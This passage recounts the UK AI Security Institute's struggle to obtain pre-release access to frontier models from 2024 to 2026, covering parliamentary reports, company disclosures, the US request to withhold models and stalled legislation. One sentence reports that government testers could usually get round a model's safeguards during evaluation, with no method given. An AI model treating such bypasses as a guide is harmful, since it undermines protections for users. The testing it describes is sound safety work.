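Parliament took up the Politico story within six weeks. On 28 May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, which repeated the claim that only Google DeepMind had let AISI test a model before release. The MPs were "concerned by suggestions" that the institute could not get unreleased models. "If true, this would undermine the delivery of the Institute's mission", they wrote, and in their summary they called the problem, if accurate, "a major concern".

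The MPs had reason to be careful when they brought the story to Parliament's attention, because the Politico article was their only source on which companies had withheld models. Two days before it appeared, Donelan had been asked in the Commons which models AISI would test before release, and she had not named any. Ministers had still named none when the committee finished its report.

The MPs asked the government for a list of the models AISI had tested before release, with an account of the tests and a summary of the findings. They also asked whether developers had changed anything as a result, and whether any had declined to. They wanted to know which models AISI had failed to get access to, and said the government should name any company that had refused and publish the company's reasons. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, repeated the call for names in comments carried by Wired-Gov.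 No law penalised companies for refusing, so bad publicity was the only sanction available.

In *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, Computer Weekly reported that it had asked the technology department whether AISI had tested all the models that companies had agreed to provide, and got no response. After the general election, Labour ministers replied to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 10 January 2025, in the committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025).

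They told the MPs that AISI was working with several developers, but that many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Another firm, Wiggin, reports that work was continuing on access agreements with frontier developers for testing before and after release. Fourteen months after Sunak announced his "landmark agreement", his successors were still negotiating the access it was supposed to provide. They did accept the committee's argument that Britain needed a law on AI.

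### The first named tests

By then the public record had answered some of the committee's questions, because companies and testers had begun to name models.

The Seoul summit had encouraged this. On 21 May 2024, a week before the committee reported, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. They promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be unacceptable, and not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. They also promised to disclose whether outside organisations, such as government safety institutes, had taken part in testing. A company could keep that promise by reporting that no government had tested its model. The commitments were voluntary, like those made at Bletchley.

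AISI published results for five models on 20 May, the day before the companies signed, but all five were already publicly available. AISI also planned to use a publicly accessible model in its first exercise with the American institute.

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, it disclosed that AISI had already tested the model and shared the results with its American counterpart. This was the first clear public case of a test before release. Two months earlier, Jack Clark had called such testing "very difficult to implement". The announcement suggests that the talks Clark described were real and soon led to access, though it doesn't show whether Anthropic had withheld Claude 3.

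The British and American institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of the same model before its release. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, counted this among the "first real signs of collaboration" between such bodies. Anthropic mentioned the testing when it launched the upgrade on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. They had tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards, which they could usually get round. In December they published a similar pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1.

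By the end of 2024, two of the three companies that Politico had described as withholding models had let AISI test a named model before launch. The public heard about each test only when the model came out or afterwards. That protected the companies' secrets, but it also meant that outsiders could not learn of a refusal in time to object.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the count of models

Google DeepMind, the company that Politico had credited with giving access, drew the most prominent complaint of 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as a "preview" in March without a model card, the document in which a developer explains how it built and tested a model. A six-page card followed three weeks later, and a longer report appeared around late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter published by the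 campaign group PauseAI. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that they also objected to Google's refusal to confirm whether AISI had tested the model.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It told Fortune that its models underwent checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This answered one of the lawmakers' questions five months after the public had started using the model. Google described the checks as part of its development process, which suggests that AISI tested the model before release, but it gave no dates.

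The word "preview" made the dates more important, because if a preview doesn't count as deployment, a company can release a model to the public, have it tested later and still call the test pre-deployment. To prevent this, the signatories asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, and to publish its testers' names and timelines for every release.

Other companies were also disclosing less than critics wanted. Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The commitments applied to frontier models, and companies had some freedom to decide which of their products qualified.

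The government's own figures are hard to interpret for a different reason. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told Parliament on 28 October 2025 that AISI had tested "over 30 models" since November 2023. His answer appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. He said that AISI worked both before and after deployment, but didn't say how many models it had tested at each stage. The figure therefore shows that AISI had become busy, but not how often companies gave it a model early enough for testing to change the release.

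Narayan gave the same figure six months later, on 28 April 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI had presumably tested more models in the meantime, so officials may have reused an old number. This time he added that AISI's findings led to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment", which is part of what the committee had asked about in 2024, but he gave no examples. Among the companies whose models AISI had tested, he named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic but not Meta, which had been the most reluctant of the four in 2024. His list was not meant to be complete.

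In May 2026 a minister went further, telling Parliament that AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies prior to the deployment of models", including on Anthropic's Mythos, according to Westminster Brief. "Engaged" is as vague as the "real engagement" AISI had reported two years earlier. The evidence is better for Mythos, because other organisations had also described AISI's early access to it.

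### The American request of September 2026

Until 2026 the main doubt about voluntary testing was whether the companies would cooperate. On 24 September that year, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

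Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have access. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that the request was justified "because they're American companies". Nick Clegg had defended Meta on similar grounds in 2024. The Bletchley testing statement had also given each government a role in testing models developed in its own country.

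Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request with three models launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation" of models but didn't name them. If they included the three from September, AISI was testing them about three weeks after their public release.

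Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared. They credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, but conclude that it can no longer count on early access. They want AISI to do more work that does not depend on early access, such as helping British firms that check AI systems.

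A second Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, drew a different conclusion in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The MPs called AISI's work "invaluable" and identified ten gaps in the law around it. Ministers had no statutory power to obtain a model, to demand safety evidence before its release, or to restrict or halt its deployment. Developers had no general duty to report incidents. If AISI and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe, nothing obliged the company to act on AISI's view.

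In 2024 the MPs had asked ministers to name companies that refused access, whereas their successors wanted the law to deal with refusals. A British law would also have limits, because, as the committee noted, most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company under instructions from Washington might then delay its British launch.

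### AISI's new name and department

The institute changed its name and its place in government during these years but gained no power over companies. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", since crime and security had always been part of its remit.

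The two statements can't both be entirely right. The 2023 founding paper listed bias among the harms that AISI would evaluate, and Clifford had used AISI's research on class bias to defend the Bletchley summit against critics. Dropping bias narrowed AISI's remit, even if most staff carried on as before. AISI kept the tests that had caused the arguments over access, such as those that check whether a model will help with weapons or cyberattacks.

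At the same time, Kyle announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore how its Claude models could improve public services. The partnership gave the government an interest in the success of a company whose models AISI was testing. It may also have helped AISI by giving Anthropic another reason to stay on good terms with the government.

AISI moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Narayan, who oversees the institute as AI minister, attends cabinet. In November, Burnham had the institute publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks from AI.

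### Labour's promised law

Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies building the most powerful models. On 26 July 2024, three weeks after the election, Kyle said the government remained committed to legislation and promised to consult on it "shortly". Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, complained in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025) that more than a year later there was neither a bill nor a consultation. She also recalled Kyle's promise of a law requiring frontier companies "to release their safety data". Such a law would have forced them to share their own test results, which is a smaller demand than handing over an unreleased model.

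None of Manancourt's confirmed stories from his last months at Politico is about the bill. Hersey noticed in November 2024 that Britain seemed to be moving away from making developers submit models for testing.

In their January 2025 reply to the science committee, ministers agreed that specific legislation was necessary and said they would consult on how it should cover the most powerful models, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, but Burges Salmon describes the purpose as strengthening AISI's role in leading "voluntary collaboration" with developers. Such a law would have made the institute harder to abolish, but companies could still have refused to give it access to their models.

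Officials got as far as drafting a bill, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. On 8 July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark still told Parliament that the government "will bring forward AI legislation", according to Parallel Parliament. Two days later an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. Clark answered on 18 July that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Her answer was close to the position of Sunak's white paper. It avoided the question, because the manifesto promise had concerned a handful of developers, not most AI systems.

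Burnham's ministers have sounded more worried about AI but have been no more definite about a frontier law. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government struggling in October to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. A few days later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without people to enforce them. AISI, by contrast, employs more than a hundred technical experts but has no law to enforce.

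Ministers are instead pursuing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for essential services such as energy and health, extend them to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October ministers said they would consider using the bill to address some AI risks, including through the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. They did not propose using it to give AISI access to unreleased models.

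On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI systems able to improve themselves without human direction could bring the world to "a dangerous tipping point". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his response. He created a cabinet committee on AI and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. One of its four principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. At home, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models. The next day, Khan noted in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) that the government had still not committed to new AI laws.
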